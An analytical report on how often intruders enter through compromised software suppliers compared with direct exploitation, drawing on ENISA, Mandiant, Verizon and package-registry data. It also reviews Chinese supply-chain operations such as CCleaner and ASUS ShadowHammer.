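| IQT Labs | A publicly reported compromise | 183 | Public reporting and outside contributions |
| Ohm and colleagues | A malicious package with recoverable code | 174 | Advisories, blogs and registry mirrors |
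| Guo and colleagues | A malicious version of an npm package | 6,420 | Academic collections, advisories and mirrors |
| *Autonomous OSS Threat Detection via Taxonomy-Aligned LLMs* | An open-source incident | 999 | Advisories and government alerts |

Part of the difference comes from the rules for inclusion. ENISA leaves out packages with imitated names, the method behind 61% of the Backstabber's collection, because publishing them doesn't involve breaking into a supplier. The package collections cover only public registries, so they can't include a tampered update to a commercial product like SolarWinds'.

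The rest of the difference comes from who investigates. When intruders get into a ministry or a large company, the victim has reason to pay for a long investigation, and the security firm that carries it out often names a group. ENISA took its attributions from reports on such investigations. A registry administrator who deletes a fake package only needs to establish that it is malicious, and the advisory typically records little more than the package's name and version. *An Analysis of Malicious Packages in Open-Source Software in the Wild* notes that malicious packages often come without any information about who released them, and uses security companies' reports to identify the campaigns.

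Catalogues of notable incidents also favour the unusual. The *Catalog of Supply Chain Compromises* from the CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source cloud software, aims to cover many kinds of attack rather than every incident, so it is more likely to include a novel intelligence operation than yet another malicious package with a misspelt name.

Most of the attacks with a named culprit in ENISA's table are attributed to states, but the Atlantic Council attributed only between a quarter and a third of the attacks in Breaking Trust to states. The evidence that most malicious packages come from criminals is indirect. Ohm and colleagues found that 55% of their packages were mainly after data, often login keys and system information, and only 3% were directly after money. A developer's keys would be useful to spies as well as to criminals, who can sell them.

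Some attacks through package registries have been attributed to named groups. In *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks*, Tan, Brierley and colleagues (2026) mention incidents attributed to Lazarus, a North Korean group, in which the attackers split their malware across several packages. They also point out that large collections, such as one of 16,272 packages from the Open Source Security Foundation, treat each package as an isolated case. A state operation like this would appear there as several unrelated entries. Google Cloud attributes a run of package compromises between February and May 2026 to a group it calls UNC6780, also known as TeamPCP.

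The package collections have a further limitation as evidence of how attackers choose a route. Somebody who uploads a package with a misspelt name is usually waiting for whoever installs it, with no particular network in mind that they could have attacked directly. The count of 16,272 malicious packages therefore doesn't measure how often attackers chose a supplier over a direct break-in. The state-linked groups in ENISA's study are more likely to have had particular organisations or countries in mind, so for them it makes sense to ask what else they could have tried.

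## How intrusions begin: incident-response and breach statistics

Incident-response firms are better placed than catalogues of supplier attacks to show how often attackers use the supplier route, because organisations hire them after break-ins of every kind. The catalogues leave out intrusions that didn't begin with a supplier. Some firms publish yearly figures on how the intruders got in, and some of the most detailed are in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). Mandiant, which belongs to Google, has published such statistics since 2010, and this edition draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations during 2025.

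### From a break-in to a category

An investigator usually starts with whatever revealed the intrusion, such as an alert, a call from the police or a ransom note, and works back through logs and other traces to the earliest evidence. The incident-response firm then assigns the case to one initial access vector. The published shares for each vector cover only the cases in which the firm could identify one.

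The way cases are classified affects the totals. Mandiant counts an intrusion as an exploit only if the vulnerability has a CVE identifier, the number assigned to a known software flaw in a public catalogue. It typically counts a case as "stolen credentials" if the first evidence is a login with a valid password. If a malicious package had copied that password from a developer's laptop months earlier, and no trace of the package survived, the case would probably still be counted as stolen credentials.

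Mandiant defines "prior compromise" as an intruder's use of a foothold that a separate group had already established. In one 2025 case, a malicious advertisement led an employee to a compromised website, where they downloaded a backdoored copy of a popular program for logging in to remote machines. The group behind the website gave its access to another group, which stole customer data and deployed ransomware. The first group got in through a compromised website, but under Mandiant's definition the ransomware group got in through a prior compromise. The definition would also cover a group that bought access from someone who had tampered with a supplier's update, so this category could hide some supplier compromises.

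Cases also drop out of the figures when the evidence has gone, and this probably happens more often when the intruders are spies. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary by a vice-president of the firm (Kutscher 2026), notes that intruders using a backdoor called BRICKSTORM stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, so an organisation that keeps its logs for the standard 90 days has no record of how they got in. The median espionage intrusion in 2025 went undetected for 122 days, compared with 14 days for all cases and nine for ransomware. States were behind most of the attributed supplier attacks in ENISA's 2021 study. If spies use suppliers more than criminals do, losing their cases makes the supplier route look rarer than it is.

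### What Mandiant found in 2025

| Vector | Share of cases with a known vector | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits | 32% | Software vulnerabilities with a CVE identifier |
| Voice phishing | 11% | Phone calls that trick staff into giving access |
| Prior compromise | 10% | Access that another group had already gained |
| Stolen credentials | 9% | Passwords that criminals stole, bought or found exposed |
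| Web compromise | 8% | Infected websites and malicious advertisements |
| Email phishing | 6% | Deceptive emails |
| Insider threat | 6% | Mostly North Korean IT workers hired under false identities |
| Third-party compromise | 5% | Access gained at one organisation and used against another |
| Other | 13% | Software supply-chain compromise, brute force, server compromise and others |

Exploits were the most common way in for the sixth year running, at 32%. Direct attacks on the victim's own systems had a larger share, because the "other" category includes brute force (guessing passwords in bulk) and SQL injection (an attack on the database behind a website).

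Mandiant's chart groups software supply-chain compromise under "other" with at least four more vectors, so its share must be below 13%. The smallest vector with its own slice is third-party compromise, at 5%. If the chart names every vector at least that common, as would be natural, supply-chain compromise accounts for no more than about 5%.

An appendix to the report allows a closer estimate, based on the MITRE ATT&CK techniques that Mandiant's investigators saw in each case. One case can involve many techniques. The investigators recorded compromise of the software supply chain in 1.5% of cases and exploitation of a public-facing application in 27.7%.

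The appendix doesn't give the number of cases, but the published percentages imply that there were 412. They fit multiples of 1/412, and the industry shares, converted to whole numbers of cases, add up to exactly 412. On that basis, software supply-chain compromise appeared in six investigations and exploitation of public-facing applications in 114, or 19 times as many.

The six cases are counted against all investigations, so their share of those with a known vector would be larger. Voice phishing appears in 6.1% of all Mandiant's cases and 11% of those with a known vector, which suggests that investigators established the vector in about 55% of cases, or roughly 228. Six cases would be about 2.6% of that number.

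The 2.6% estimate assumes that investigators tagged supply-chain cases consistently, and there is some evidence that they didn't tag every case consistently. Third-party compromise was the vector in 5% of cases, or about 11 of 228, yet only two cases have the corresponding ATT&CK tag, "Trusted Relationship". Investigators may have used other tags for these cases, such as the valid accounts tag. If they also left the supply-chain tag off some cases, the true share would be above 2.6%. The data can't support an estimate much more precise than 1.5% to 5%, and they don't suggest that supplier compromise was about as common as exploitation among the organisations that hired Mandiant.

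### The year the share reached 17%

In 2021, supply-chain compromise was the second most common initial vector. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2022* put it at 17% of cases with a known vector, up from less than 1% in 2020. The report's introduction describes the supply chain as being as attractive a target as ever.

SolarWinds accounted for 86% of those supply-chain cases, or about 14.6% of all cases with a known vector. All other supplier compromises together made up about 2.4%. Without the SolarWinds cases, the supply-chain share for 2021 would have been 2.8%, close to the estimate for 2025.

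| Vector | 2020 | 2021 | 2021 without SolarWinds | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits | 29% | 37% | 43% | 32% | 32% |
| Phishing | 23% | 11% | 13% | 22% | 17% |
| Prior compromise | – | 14% | 16% | 12% | 10% |
| Stolen credentials | – | 9% | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| Supply-chain compromise | under 1% | 17% | 2.8% | in no named category | about 1.5–5% |

The middle column is recalculated from the published figures, and the 2025 phishing figure combines voice and email phishing. The recalculation shows that one large supplier operation changes every other number in the table, because the shares must add up to 100%. The share for exploits falls by five points between 2021 and 2022 with the SolarWinds cases included, and by 11 points without them.

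The label "2021" is also imprecise, because that edition covers investigations from October 2020 to December 2021. The SolarWinds compromise became public in December 2020. The intruders had entered victims' networks earlier, but the victims called in investigators only once they knew. A supplier compromise that nobody discovers for a year therefore adds nothing to the figures for the year it happened, then adds many cases at once when it is discovered.

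Mandiant's *M-Trends 2023* (2023) no longer gave supply-chain compromise its own category for 2022. Third-party compromise, "other" and the remaining small categories each accounted for 4% or less. If supply-chain cases were counted in one of these, their share had fallen to a quarter of its 2021 level or lower. The 17% share in 2021 would then have been a poor forecast for 2022, just as the 2020 share was for 2021.

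Exploitation figures also depend on single events, but less so. In Dark Reading's *3 Flaws, 1 War Dominated Cyber-Threat Landscape in 2022*, Mandiant analyst Luke McNamara compares the SolarWinds spike with the effect of Log4j, a flaw in a widely used logging library, and attributes much of the increase in exploitation to "the impact of one singular incident". About 36% of Mandiant's investigations in 2022 involved an exploit, and 16% involved Log4j. In 2025, malware from an extortion campaign that exploited a flaw in Oracle's business software appeared in 13 Mandiant investigations (3.2%), about twice as many as were tagged as software supply-chain compromise.

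Attackers exploited many flaws besides Log4j in 2022, so exploitation would have remained a leading vector without it. Supply-chain compromise would have been a minor vector in 2021 without SolarWinds. A five-year average is therefore a reasonable forecast for exploitation, but an average for supply-chain compromise would mostly reflect whether the period included an incident like SolarWinds.

Regional figures are even less stable. In Japan and the Asia-Pacific region, exploits fell from 64% of cases with a known vector in 2024 to 33% in 2025. The region's percentages for how long intruders went undetected are consistent with a total of 51 investigations in 2025, and the vector is known for only some of them, so a few cases could account for much of the change. Exploits made up 51% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa and 28% in the Americas. Supply-chain compromise was not among the top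 three vectors in either of those regions.

### Ransomware crews and spies

In Mandiant's separate breakdown for ransomware, prior compromise led with 30%, twice its 2024 share, followed by exploits at 27%, brute force at 20%, stolen credentials and web compromise at 10% each, and "other" at 3%. These percentages closely match counts of nine, eight, six, three, three and one, or 30 cases out of about 54 ransomware investigations in the year.

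On that reading, at most one of the 30 ransomware intrusions is recorded as a software supply-chain compromise. Some of the nine prior compromises could have begun at a supplier, but Mandiant says the groups who sold or handed over the access had most often gained it through compromised websites. Ransomware crews have attacked through suppliers, as REvil did with Kaseya in 2021, but in 2025 they mostly bought access, exploited a known or new flaw, or guessed a password. These methods all take few resources and let a crew choose among whichever victims became available.

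The statistics have no equivalent breakdown for espionage. This is a serious gap because intelligence services are the attackers most associated with patiently compromising suppliers. It also makes the pooled figures harder to interpret. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups Mandiant encountered in 2025, up from 8% in 2024, while the financially motivated share fell from 55% to 41%. If spies and criminals favour different routes, the overall share of each route could move by several points without any group changing its behaviour.

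Mandiant's account of espionage in 2025 is mostly descriptive. Several groups, including a suspected cluster of APT44 (Google's name for Sandworm) and a Chinese group that overlaps with Salt Typhoon, compromised service providers to steal data from the providers' customers. In one such operation, a suspected UNC5221 cluster entered an online software provider and moved on to a legal organisation and an American government organisation, looking for files on national security and trade. These operations relied on compromised third parties rather than tampered software.

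Kutscher describes espionage groups, including the one that overlaps with Salt Typhoon, directly attacking VPN appliances and routers, which typically can't run the software that detects intruders on ordinary computers. He also reports that attackers first exploited flaws an average of seven days before the vendor released a fix. For a group with a supply of zero-days, a direct break-in can be quiet as well as quick, which removes one of the usual reasons for going through a supplier.

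The caseload of CERT-EU, which handles cyber incidents for European Union institutions, may be the closest thing to a sample of espionage cases. In its report on 2025, attackers exploited vulnerabilities in seven of nine significant incidents. Government bodies attract spies, so this is some evidence that spies too mostly exploit vulnerabilities. But criminals also attack governments, and with nine cases the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 45% to 94%.

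Cloud intrusions, in which the attacker gets into data or accounts that the victim keeps on a provider's systems, begin very differently. Exploits account for only 6% of Mandiant's cloud cases and third-party compromise for 17%, behind voice phishing at 23%. One group, UNC6395, broke into an online software provider and stole many of its customers' authentication tokens, which let one program log in to another. It used them to copy the customers' code and search it for more keys. Organisations that keep their data with outside services give intruders more connections to follow and fewer servers to exploit. The mix of routes therefore depends partly on how victims have arranged their systems, not only on what attackers prefer.

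### Other series

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, using cases from the company's own investigators, police forces, forensic firms, law firms, insurers and industry groups. Of these breaches, 31% began with the exploitation of a software vulnerability. Exploitation had overtaken credential abuse, which accounted for 13%, as the most common way in.

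Verizon's 31% is very close to Mandiant's 32%, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because the two organisations use different categories and may have counted some of the same incidents. Verizon interprets its figure as evidence that hackers are shifting from tricking people to exploiting systems, though 69% of breaches still began in some other way. The shift may be real, but the same change could have occurred because companies adopted better login checks, which made stolen passwords work less often even if attackers tried them just as much.

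ENISA's *Threat Landscape 2025* has the opposite order, with phishing accounting for about 60% of intrusions and vulnerability exploitation for 21.3%. ENISA's broader definition of phishing, which includes fraudulent phone calls and malicious advertising, explains part of the difference. But the nearest equivalent in Mandiant's table, the sum of voice phishing, email phishing and web compromise, is still only 25%. The rest of the gap must come from which incidents each organisation hears about and how it records them.

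Exploitation still ranks first or second in every one of these series, and its share is always at least a fifth. Neither ENISA's series nor Mandiant's current chart has a separate category for supply-chain compromise. That is only weak evidence that such compromises are rare, since the compilers may never have defined the category. The stronger evidence is Mandiant's tag count and the low shares Mandiant reported for supply-chain compromise in 2020 and, excluding SolarWinds, in 2021.

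### Victims, operations and attempts

All these percentages are shares of victims, so a single operation such as SolarWinds can produce many cases. Mandiant's chart of the campaigns it investigated in 2025 lists Shai-Hulud, an npm worm, once, however many organisations it infected. But Mandiant doesn't publish a breakdown of campaigns by vector.

Mandiant's figures also do not measure how many organisations a compromise reached. Of the customers that downloaded the tampered SolarWinds update, only those that called in Mandiant could appear in the figures. An organisation that received the first-stage malware but saw no further activity from the attackers might simply have removed the software. The report's statistics cover what Mandiant calls targeted attack activity, so they probably exclude routine infections by fake packages too.

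Breach statistics can put the attack on a supplier in a different category from the attacks on its customers. If an intruder phished an employee of a software company, altered the company's product and entered ten customers through it, the software company's investigator would record phishing, while the customers' investigators would record a supply-chain compromise. If only the software company's investigator contributed to the statistics, the whole operation would appear as one case of phishing.

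The series also leave out failed attacks. Verizon defines a breach as an incident in which somebody gains unauthorised access to confidential data, so its figures exclude attacks that the victim blocked. If the 114 exploitation cases in Mandiant's investigations were the successes among a million automated attempts, while the six supply-chain cases came from two or three operations, then compromising a supplier was much more dependable. If hundreds of attackers had tried to get into suppliers and nearly all had failed, it was a poor method. The published shares would be the same either way, and a response firm can't tell which happened because it arrives only after somebody has got in.

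## How definitions and sampling change the figures

In its 2026 figures, Verizon found third-party involvement in 48% of breaches, up from 30% a year earlier, while incident-response data show much smaller shares for supplier attacks. Mandiant put third-party compromise at 5% of its 2025 cases, and adding software supply-chain compromise at its highest plausible share would raise that to only about 10%. The two datasets cover mostly the same months, so the gap must come from what each firm counted and whose breaches it saw.

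### What Verizon means by a third party

SOCRadar's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), a security company's summary of the report, lists three kinds of breach that qualify. Attackers may exploit a flaw in a vendor's software to get into an organisation that uses it, break into a vendor that stores the organisation's data, or use a vendor's network connection or login to get inside the organisation. In *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), the security blogger jcmunera describes the software category slightly more broadly, as the compromise of any product or component the victim uses, and adds that most stories about a single exploited vulnerability belong in it.

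Verizon's third-party figure combines tampered updates with ordinary exploits. Alex Pinto, who leads the research, said when he presented the 2025 report that the figure includes software vulnerabilities because "your choice of vendor influences if you are vulnerable or not", according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

That definition is useful to a company deciding what to buy, but it doesn't help us compare supplier attacks with direct ones. If an intruder exploits an unpatched firewall, Verizon can record the breach both as vulnerability exploitation and as third-party involvement. Some breaches are therefore counted in both the 48% for third-party involvement and Verizon's 31% for exploitation, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that suppliers are now the more common way in.

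The published totals allow a rough estimate of how large the overlap could be. Verizon's 31% applies to about 20,000 breaches, excluding employees' errors and misuse, so about 6,200 began with an exploit. Its 48% applies to more than 22,000 breaches, so about 10,600 involved a third party. If every exploited flaw was in a vendor's product, exploits would account for almost three-fifths of the third-party breaches. The remaining 4,400 or so would be about 20% of all breaches, still four times Mandiant's 5%.

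Part of the remaining difference comes from how the reports label breaches. Mandiant gives each case one initial vector, whereas Verizon treats third-party involvement as a property that a breach can have whatever its vector. In 2024, criminals used stolen passwords to take data that companies kept with Snowflake, a cloud data provider. TechTarget, a technology publisher, gives this as the example of a breach at a vendor that hosts an organisation's data, but an investigator following Mandiant's rules would probably have recorded it as stolen credentials.

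The industry figures also suggest an overlap. The four industries below rank in the same order on both measures in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026).

| Industry | Breaches that began with an exploited vulnerability | Breaches involving a third party |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 38% | 61% |
| Education | 34% | 40% |
| Finance and insurance | 22% | 34% |
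| Healthcare | 20% | 32% |

Four industries are too few to establish much, and Verizon warns that reporting rules and sample sizes also affect comparisons between industries. But we would expect this pattern if many of the third-party breaches were exploits.

Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), already blurred this distinction by calling the 48% "third-party supply chain breaches". Two days later, Expert Insights published *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026). That headline overstates the share, because Verizon counted more than 31,000 incidents and the 10,600 third-party breaches are about a third of them.

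Definitions affect the figures for direct routes too. In Verizon's data, the share of breaches that began with credential abuse fell from 22% to 13% in a year, but it would have fallen only to 16% without a new category for pretexting, in which the attacker invents a story to manipulate someone in a live conversation. Counting credential abuse at any stage of a breach raises the share to 39%.

### Packages, forecasts and flaws

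Sonatype, which sells tools for managing open-source software, has published much larger numbers. Its successive counts of supply-chain attacks were 216, 929, 12,000 and 88,000, a roughly 400-fold increase. Sonatype counts each malicious package as an attack, so these figures have the same weakness as the academic package collections.

The Ruby campaign of February 2020 included 700 or more packages, over three times Sonatype's starting figure of 216. If Sonatype's 88,000 packages had the same ratio of packages to operations as the Backstabber's collection (174 packages from at most 38 operations), they would come from about 19,000 operations. The true number could be far lower, because attackers can now publish hundreds of packages in a day. Malicious packages have almost certainly become more common, but the number of operations could have grown far less than 400-fold.

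In July 2021, ENISA forecast four times as many supply-chain attacks that year as in 2020. Its list had eight attacks reported in 2020 and 16 in roughly the first six months of 2021. Doubling the 16 gives 32 for the full year, which is four times eight. With so few cases, the underlying rate could have risen anywhere from less than twofold to about tenfold, even if ENISA had found every attack.

ENISA dated each supply-chain attack by the month somebody reported it, not the month it happened, so a burst of reports in early 2021 could reflect closer searching after SolarWinds as well as more attacks.

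Later data offer little support for a lasting fourfold rise, although no later series uses ENISA's definition. The Breaking Trust dataset gained 35 attacks between its 2020 and 2021 editions, then 51 more by its September 2023 edition. Mandiant's supply-chain share jumped in 2021, but almost all of the increase came from SolarWinds, and the increase disappeared the next year.

Some catalogues are larger because they include attacks in which nobody compromised a supplier. The Atlantic Council's codebook covers apps that attackers wrote themselves, code signed with a stolen or purchased certificate, and distribution by phishing or infected USB sticks. An attacker who signs their own malware with such a certificate uses a supplier's reputation, but the supplier's products may be untouched.

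Counting flaws in widely used libraries can inflate the total further. Log4j reached thousands of products through their suppliers, so some people call its exploitation a supply-chain attack. Mandiant counted it as exploitation, but reclassifying those cases, 16% of its 2022 investigations, would have made supply-chain compromise one of that year's leading vectors.

### ENISA's test for what doesn't count

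ENISA counts an incident as a supply-chain attack only if it includes an attack on a supplier and an attack on a customer. It warned that misclassifying incidents could lead to wrong conclusions about trends, and it gave examples of cases that didn't meet this definition.

The clearest example involves Centreon, a French company that makes software for monitoring computer systems. For three years, Sandworm broke into organisations in France, mainly IT providers, by exploiting outdated, internet-facing copies of the software. ENISA cites a headline that called this a three-year supply-chain attack, but disagrees because nobody had compromised Centreon itself and the flaws were unintentional. Under the definition SOCRadar gives for Verizon's figure, the same break-ins would count as third-party breaches.

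ENISA also excluded flaws that nobody had used in an attack, such as one in security camera firmware and others in add-ons for a popular code editor. The new public-registry packages it left out included one from a security researcher. ENISA's criteria would probably also exclude most of the packages counted in totals like Sonatype's.

The test is harder to apply to the Kaseya attack, which ENISA did include. Attackers exploited a zero-day in Kaseya's remote-management software, then used it to send ransomware to organisations whose computers were managed through it, many of them customers of IT service providers. ENISA's study came out within weeks of the attack, when investigators were still establishing which servers the attackers had exploited. If the servers belonged to the service providers, the attack would look much like the one on Centreon's product. It would still pass the test,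 but with the service providers as the compromised suppliers.

### Whose breaches get counted

Even with an agreed definition, nobody has a random sample of intrusions. Incident-response firms see organisations that have noticed something serious and can afford to hire them. SOCRadar reports that about 96% of the ransomware victims whose size Verizon knew were small or medium-sized, and that 55% of breaches at such organisations involved a third party. Mandiant's clients are probably larger on average. A developer who finds a malicious package on a laptop will usually delete it and change some passwords without hiring anyone. Incident-response data therefore particularly understate criminal attacks through package registries.

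Lists compiled from news reports are likely to overstate how often attackers go through suppliers, because they probably include a larger share of known supplier compromises than of known direct break-ins. A compromised supplier often has to warn all its customers, and any of them may talk to a journalist. A company that loses data through its own unpatched server may tell only a regulator and its insurer.

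Verizon's sample may have shifted in the same direction. Its almost one hundred data contributors change from year to year, and for the 2026 edition it expanded its bulk collection of data from large extortion and espionage campaigns. Such campaigns often exploit one product or vendor to reach many organisations. Suppose the old methods would again have found 100 breaches, 30 of them involving third parties. Adding 35 more, all from campaigns against vendors, would give 65 out of 135, or 48%. The whole increase could then come from expanded collection, with no change in what attackers did. Outsiders can't tell how much of the rise came from collection, so the 60% growth figure is a poor measure of growth in supplier attacks.

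Ransomware crews' own claims are another weak source. SOCRadar reports confirmed payments for only about 9% of the victims each crew publicised, and suggests that the crews may exaggerate their lists. The payment figure alone doesn't prove exaggeration, because many real victims refuse to pay. If crews do invent victims, the effect on the third-party share depends on whether they claim to have reached those victims through a vendor.

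Attribution affects the figures for who uses the supplier route, not for how often attackers use it. Seven of ENISA's unattributed cases had happened in the previous seven months, so a state group that recently used the supplier route may not yet have any such attack attributed to it.

Some intrusions with no known entry point are probably supplier compromises. Code that arrives in a signed update looks like normal activity, so an investigator may find the intruder's later movements and never trace them back to the update. By the estimate in the previous section, about 184 of Mandiant's 412 cases in 2025 have no known entry point. If supplier compromises were three times as common among these as among the other cases, they would add about 14 to the six that investigators tagged, for a total of 20, or 5% of all cases. The bias would have to be much stronger for supplier compromise to be as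 common as exploitation.

Undiscovered intrusions are harder to allow for. ENISA accepts that some supply-chain attacks go undetected or get attributed to other causes, so every count of them is a minimum. But their share of all intrusions isn't necessarily understated, because direct break-ins also go undetected. According to jcmunera, attackers had exploited 29% of the 2025 entries in the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities before disclosure. Hidden operations by the most skilled groups add uncertainty in both directions.

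The figures also depend on whether a study counts campaigns or victims. PYMNTS's *30% of Data Breaches Involve Victims’ Third-Party Suppliers and Vendors* puts the Snowflake thefts at more than 160 affected companies, so a study could count them as one case or more than 160. Disagreements over the size of a single npm worm come from similar choices about what to count.

Some totals also include organisations that nobody hacked. The 2025 ransomware attack on the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover disrupted business at about 5,000 other organisations. They were part of a supply chain in the ordinary commercial sense, and counting them as cyberattack victims would make attacks through suppliers look much more powerful than they are.

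### Ten incidents under three definitions

The table below applies three definitions to ten well-known incidents. The narrow definition requires that someone altered a supplier's software before customers received it. The middle one, ENISA's, requires attacks on both a supplier and a customer, but the software need not have been altered. The wide one follows descriptions of Verizon's measure and includes any breach in which attackers exploited a vendor's product, took data that a vendor hosted, or used a vendor's access.

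| Incident | How the attackers got in | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, 2013 | Login stolen from a contractor of the American retailer | No | Yes | Yes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Tampered update to Ukrainian accounting software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equifax, 2017 | Known flaw in an open-source web framework | No | No | Yes |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Tampered update to Orion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
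| Centreon, disclosed 2021 | Flaws in outdated copies of the software | No | No | Yes |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Stolen password for the fuel company's own VPN | No | No | No |
| Kaseya, 2021 | Zero-day in remote-management software, then the service providers' control of their clients' computers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Snowflake, 2024 | Customers' stolen passwords, used to copy data held by the provider | No | No | Yes |
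| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Tokens stolen from a sales application, used to copy its customers' Salesforce data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Oracle E-Business Suite, 2025 | Zero-day in business software | No | No | Yes |
| **Share counted** | | **20%** | **50%** | **90%** |

The percentages describe only these ten incidents, which I chose because people often discuss them in connection with suppliers. A random sample would have far more cases like Colonial Pipeline, so all three shares would be lower. Even among these ten, supplier attacks can be counted as a minority or as nearly all of the cases, depending on the definition.

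Four of the nine incidents under the wide definition (Equifax, Centreon, Kaseya and Oracle) began with a vulnerability in software that the victim or its service provider was running. A table of initial access vectors would normally count them as exploitation, so exploitation would account for 40% of this sample and third-party involvement for 90%. The wide definition is unsuitable for testing whether attackers prefer suppliers to direct exploitation, because Centreon would count as both.

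Kaseya also shows how much one disputed case matters in a small sample. It has a "No" in the narrow column because ENISA classified the supplier's affected asset as existing software, not as code the supplier produced. Counting the malicious update sent through Kaseya's system as tampering would raise the narrow share from 20% to 30%.

Counting victims instead of operations also changes the figures. The SolarWinds compromise infected 18,000 customers, while the Snowflake campaign affected more than 160 companies and the Oracle campaign more than 100 victims. Even under the narrow definition, tampered software accounts for one of these three operations but about 99% of the organisations affected. However, most of the 18,000 SolarWinds customers received only the first-stage malware.

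## Chinese groups and the ShadowPad backdoor, 2017 to 2026

APT41, a Chinese group, has used both supplier compromise and direct exploitation, so its record is more useful than pooled totals for studying how an attacker chooses between them. In *APT41, A Dual Espionage and Cyber Crime Operation*, Mandiant states with high confidence that the group spies for the Chinese state and also hacks for its members' own profit, mainly targeting video game companies. Researchers have linked it, with varying confidence, to tampered versions of three widely used programs in 2017 and 2018. In early 2020 it spent seven weeks trying to exploit flaws in internet-facing equipment at dozens of organisations.

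Much of the evidence connecting the supplier attacks comes from ShadowPad, a backdoor that several Chinese groups now use to control victims' computers remotely.

### What ShadowPad is

ShadowPad appeared in 2015 as the successor to PlugX, an older backdoor popular with Chinese-speaking hackers. Its core program loads plug-ins that each add a function, and the operator can send more plug-ins to an infected computer later. In *ShadowPad*, a study for the security company SentinelOne, Hsieh and Chen investigated whether groups develop the backdoor jointly or buy it. They found that a 2015 copy of the program operators use to control infected machines had a fixed set of plug-in controls and no way for users to add new ones, so only the original developer could extend it. Most of the hundred or so samples they examined had fewer than nine plug-ins, enough to install the backdoor and communicate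 with it but little more.

Hsieh and Chen concluded that the developer sells ShadowPad privately to a few customers and sells the plug-ins separately. They inferred this from the software's design and from the career of its suspected author, who had sold malware since the early 2000s, not from sales records.

Customers do not have to write their own malware, and some groups stopped doing so once they had ShadowPad. Finding ShadowPad in a network therefore shows investigators only that the intruder was one of its users. Hsieh and Chen count at least four clusters of users in their summary and at least five, including APT41, in their main text. According to Secureworks, another security company, one Chinese government-sponsored group has used ShadowPad since at least 2017, and a growing list of others has done so since 2019. Some of these users have links to China's civilian security ministry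 and others to its army. If Secureworks's dates are right, ShadowPad is better evidence of who was responsible in the 2017 and 2018 cases than in later ones.

### NetSarang, CCleaner and ASUS

NetSarang makes tools that administrators use to manage servers at large companies. In July 2017 a financial institution noticed suspicious network requests from computers that processed its transactions. *Popular server management software hit in supply chain attack* describes how the security company Kaspersky traced the requests to NetSarang's software. Attackers had added a backdoor to five NetSarang packages, which still carried the company's valid signature. Every infected computer sent the attackers its name, user and network domain every eight hours, and the rest of the backdoor stayed locked unless they sent a key.

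Hundreds of companies used the software, and Mandiant saw first-stage infections in 13 countries. Kaspersky found the only known second-stage victim, a company in Hong Kong. It suspected that the attackers had changed NetSarang's source code or altered the software on its build servers, which turn source code into a finished product. It did not know how they had got in. The attackers had registered domains for the backdoor to use until December, so they probably expected it to last for months, but NetSarang withdrew the packages soon after Kaspersky's warning.

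CCleaner, a utility that removes unwanted files from a PC, had far more users. Attackers got malware onto the build server of its maker, Piriform, between 11 March and 4 July 2017, according to Avast's *New investigations into the CCleaner incident point to a possible third stage* (2018). Avast, a security company, bought Piriform two weeks after 4 July. The attackers had entered a developer's workstation through TeamViewer, a remote-control program. They were inside Piriform by 12 March, and the earliest surviving record of an infected customer's PC contacting them dates from 18 August, so they had spent at least five months there.

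About 2.27 million customers downloaded the infected version of CCleaner. Early reports said that 20 machines had received a second stage, but Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research team, had only four days of the attackers' records. Those 20 machines belonged to eight organisations, according to SecurityWeek. Avast then recovered the attackers' backup of their database. Its *Additional information regarding the recent CCleaner APT security incident* reports that 1,646,536 PCs had contacted the attackers' server and that 40 of them had received the second stage. Both numbers could be slightly too low because the records have a gap of about 40 hours.

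The 40 PCs were at technology and telecoms companies, and Cisco itself was on the attackers' target list. The list changed during the operation, and Avast found signs that the attackers chose targets partly by checking which companies had infected computers. They also looked at internet providers, hosting companies and domain registrars, some of which could have led to further supplier attacks.

The only established use of ShadowPad in this case was to spy on the supplier, Piriform. Avast found a custom-built copy on four of Piriform's computers, where it had recorded keystrokes since April 2017, but found none on customers' machines. Avast believes the attackers meant to send ShadowPad to customers as a third stage, but it has no sample of that stage.

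Avast was attacked again in 2019, and the target was apparently CCleaner. PCrisk's *Avast Reveals Second Attack Targeting CCleaner* describes an intruder who stole an employee's login and tried to give it more privileges, which alerted Avast's staff. Avast stopped releasing new versions of CCleaner on 25 September, sent users a newly signed update on 15 October and revoked the old certificate. The choice of target isn't evidence that the same attacker returned, since a program with millions of users would interest many groups.

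Kaspersky called the third operation ShadowHammer. It used ASUS Live Update, which comes installed on most new ASUS computers and fetches their updates. Between at least June and November 2018, ASUS's own servers delivered tampered copies with valid ASUS signatures. Kaspersky (2019) counted more than 57,000 of its own users with the code on their machines. In its first announcement, Kaspersky (2019) estimated that the attack may have affected more than a million people, while CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2019-007* (2019) estimated around 500,000 computers.

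The tampered program compared the computer's MAC address, a number that identifies its network hardware, with a built-in list. If the address matched, the program fetched a second stage. If not, it sent nothing, which helps explain why it went unnoticed for months, while the NetSarang backdoor's activity had exposed it within weeks. Kaspersky recovered more than 600 addresses, but some were pairs belonging to a single machine, so the known list covers fewer computers.

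Nobody has publicly identified the owners of most of the targeted MAC addresses. Mandiant saw one of the addresses on a computer at a telecoms company. Another belonged to software that engineers often use for testing. Kaspersky couldn't say how the attackers had obtained the addresses or got into ASUS. The attackers modified an ASUS program from 2015 and signed it with certificates that ASUS used for some of its other software. Kaspersky infers that they copied the certificates or used an ASUS machine that held them, without reaching the company's better-protected signing equipment.

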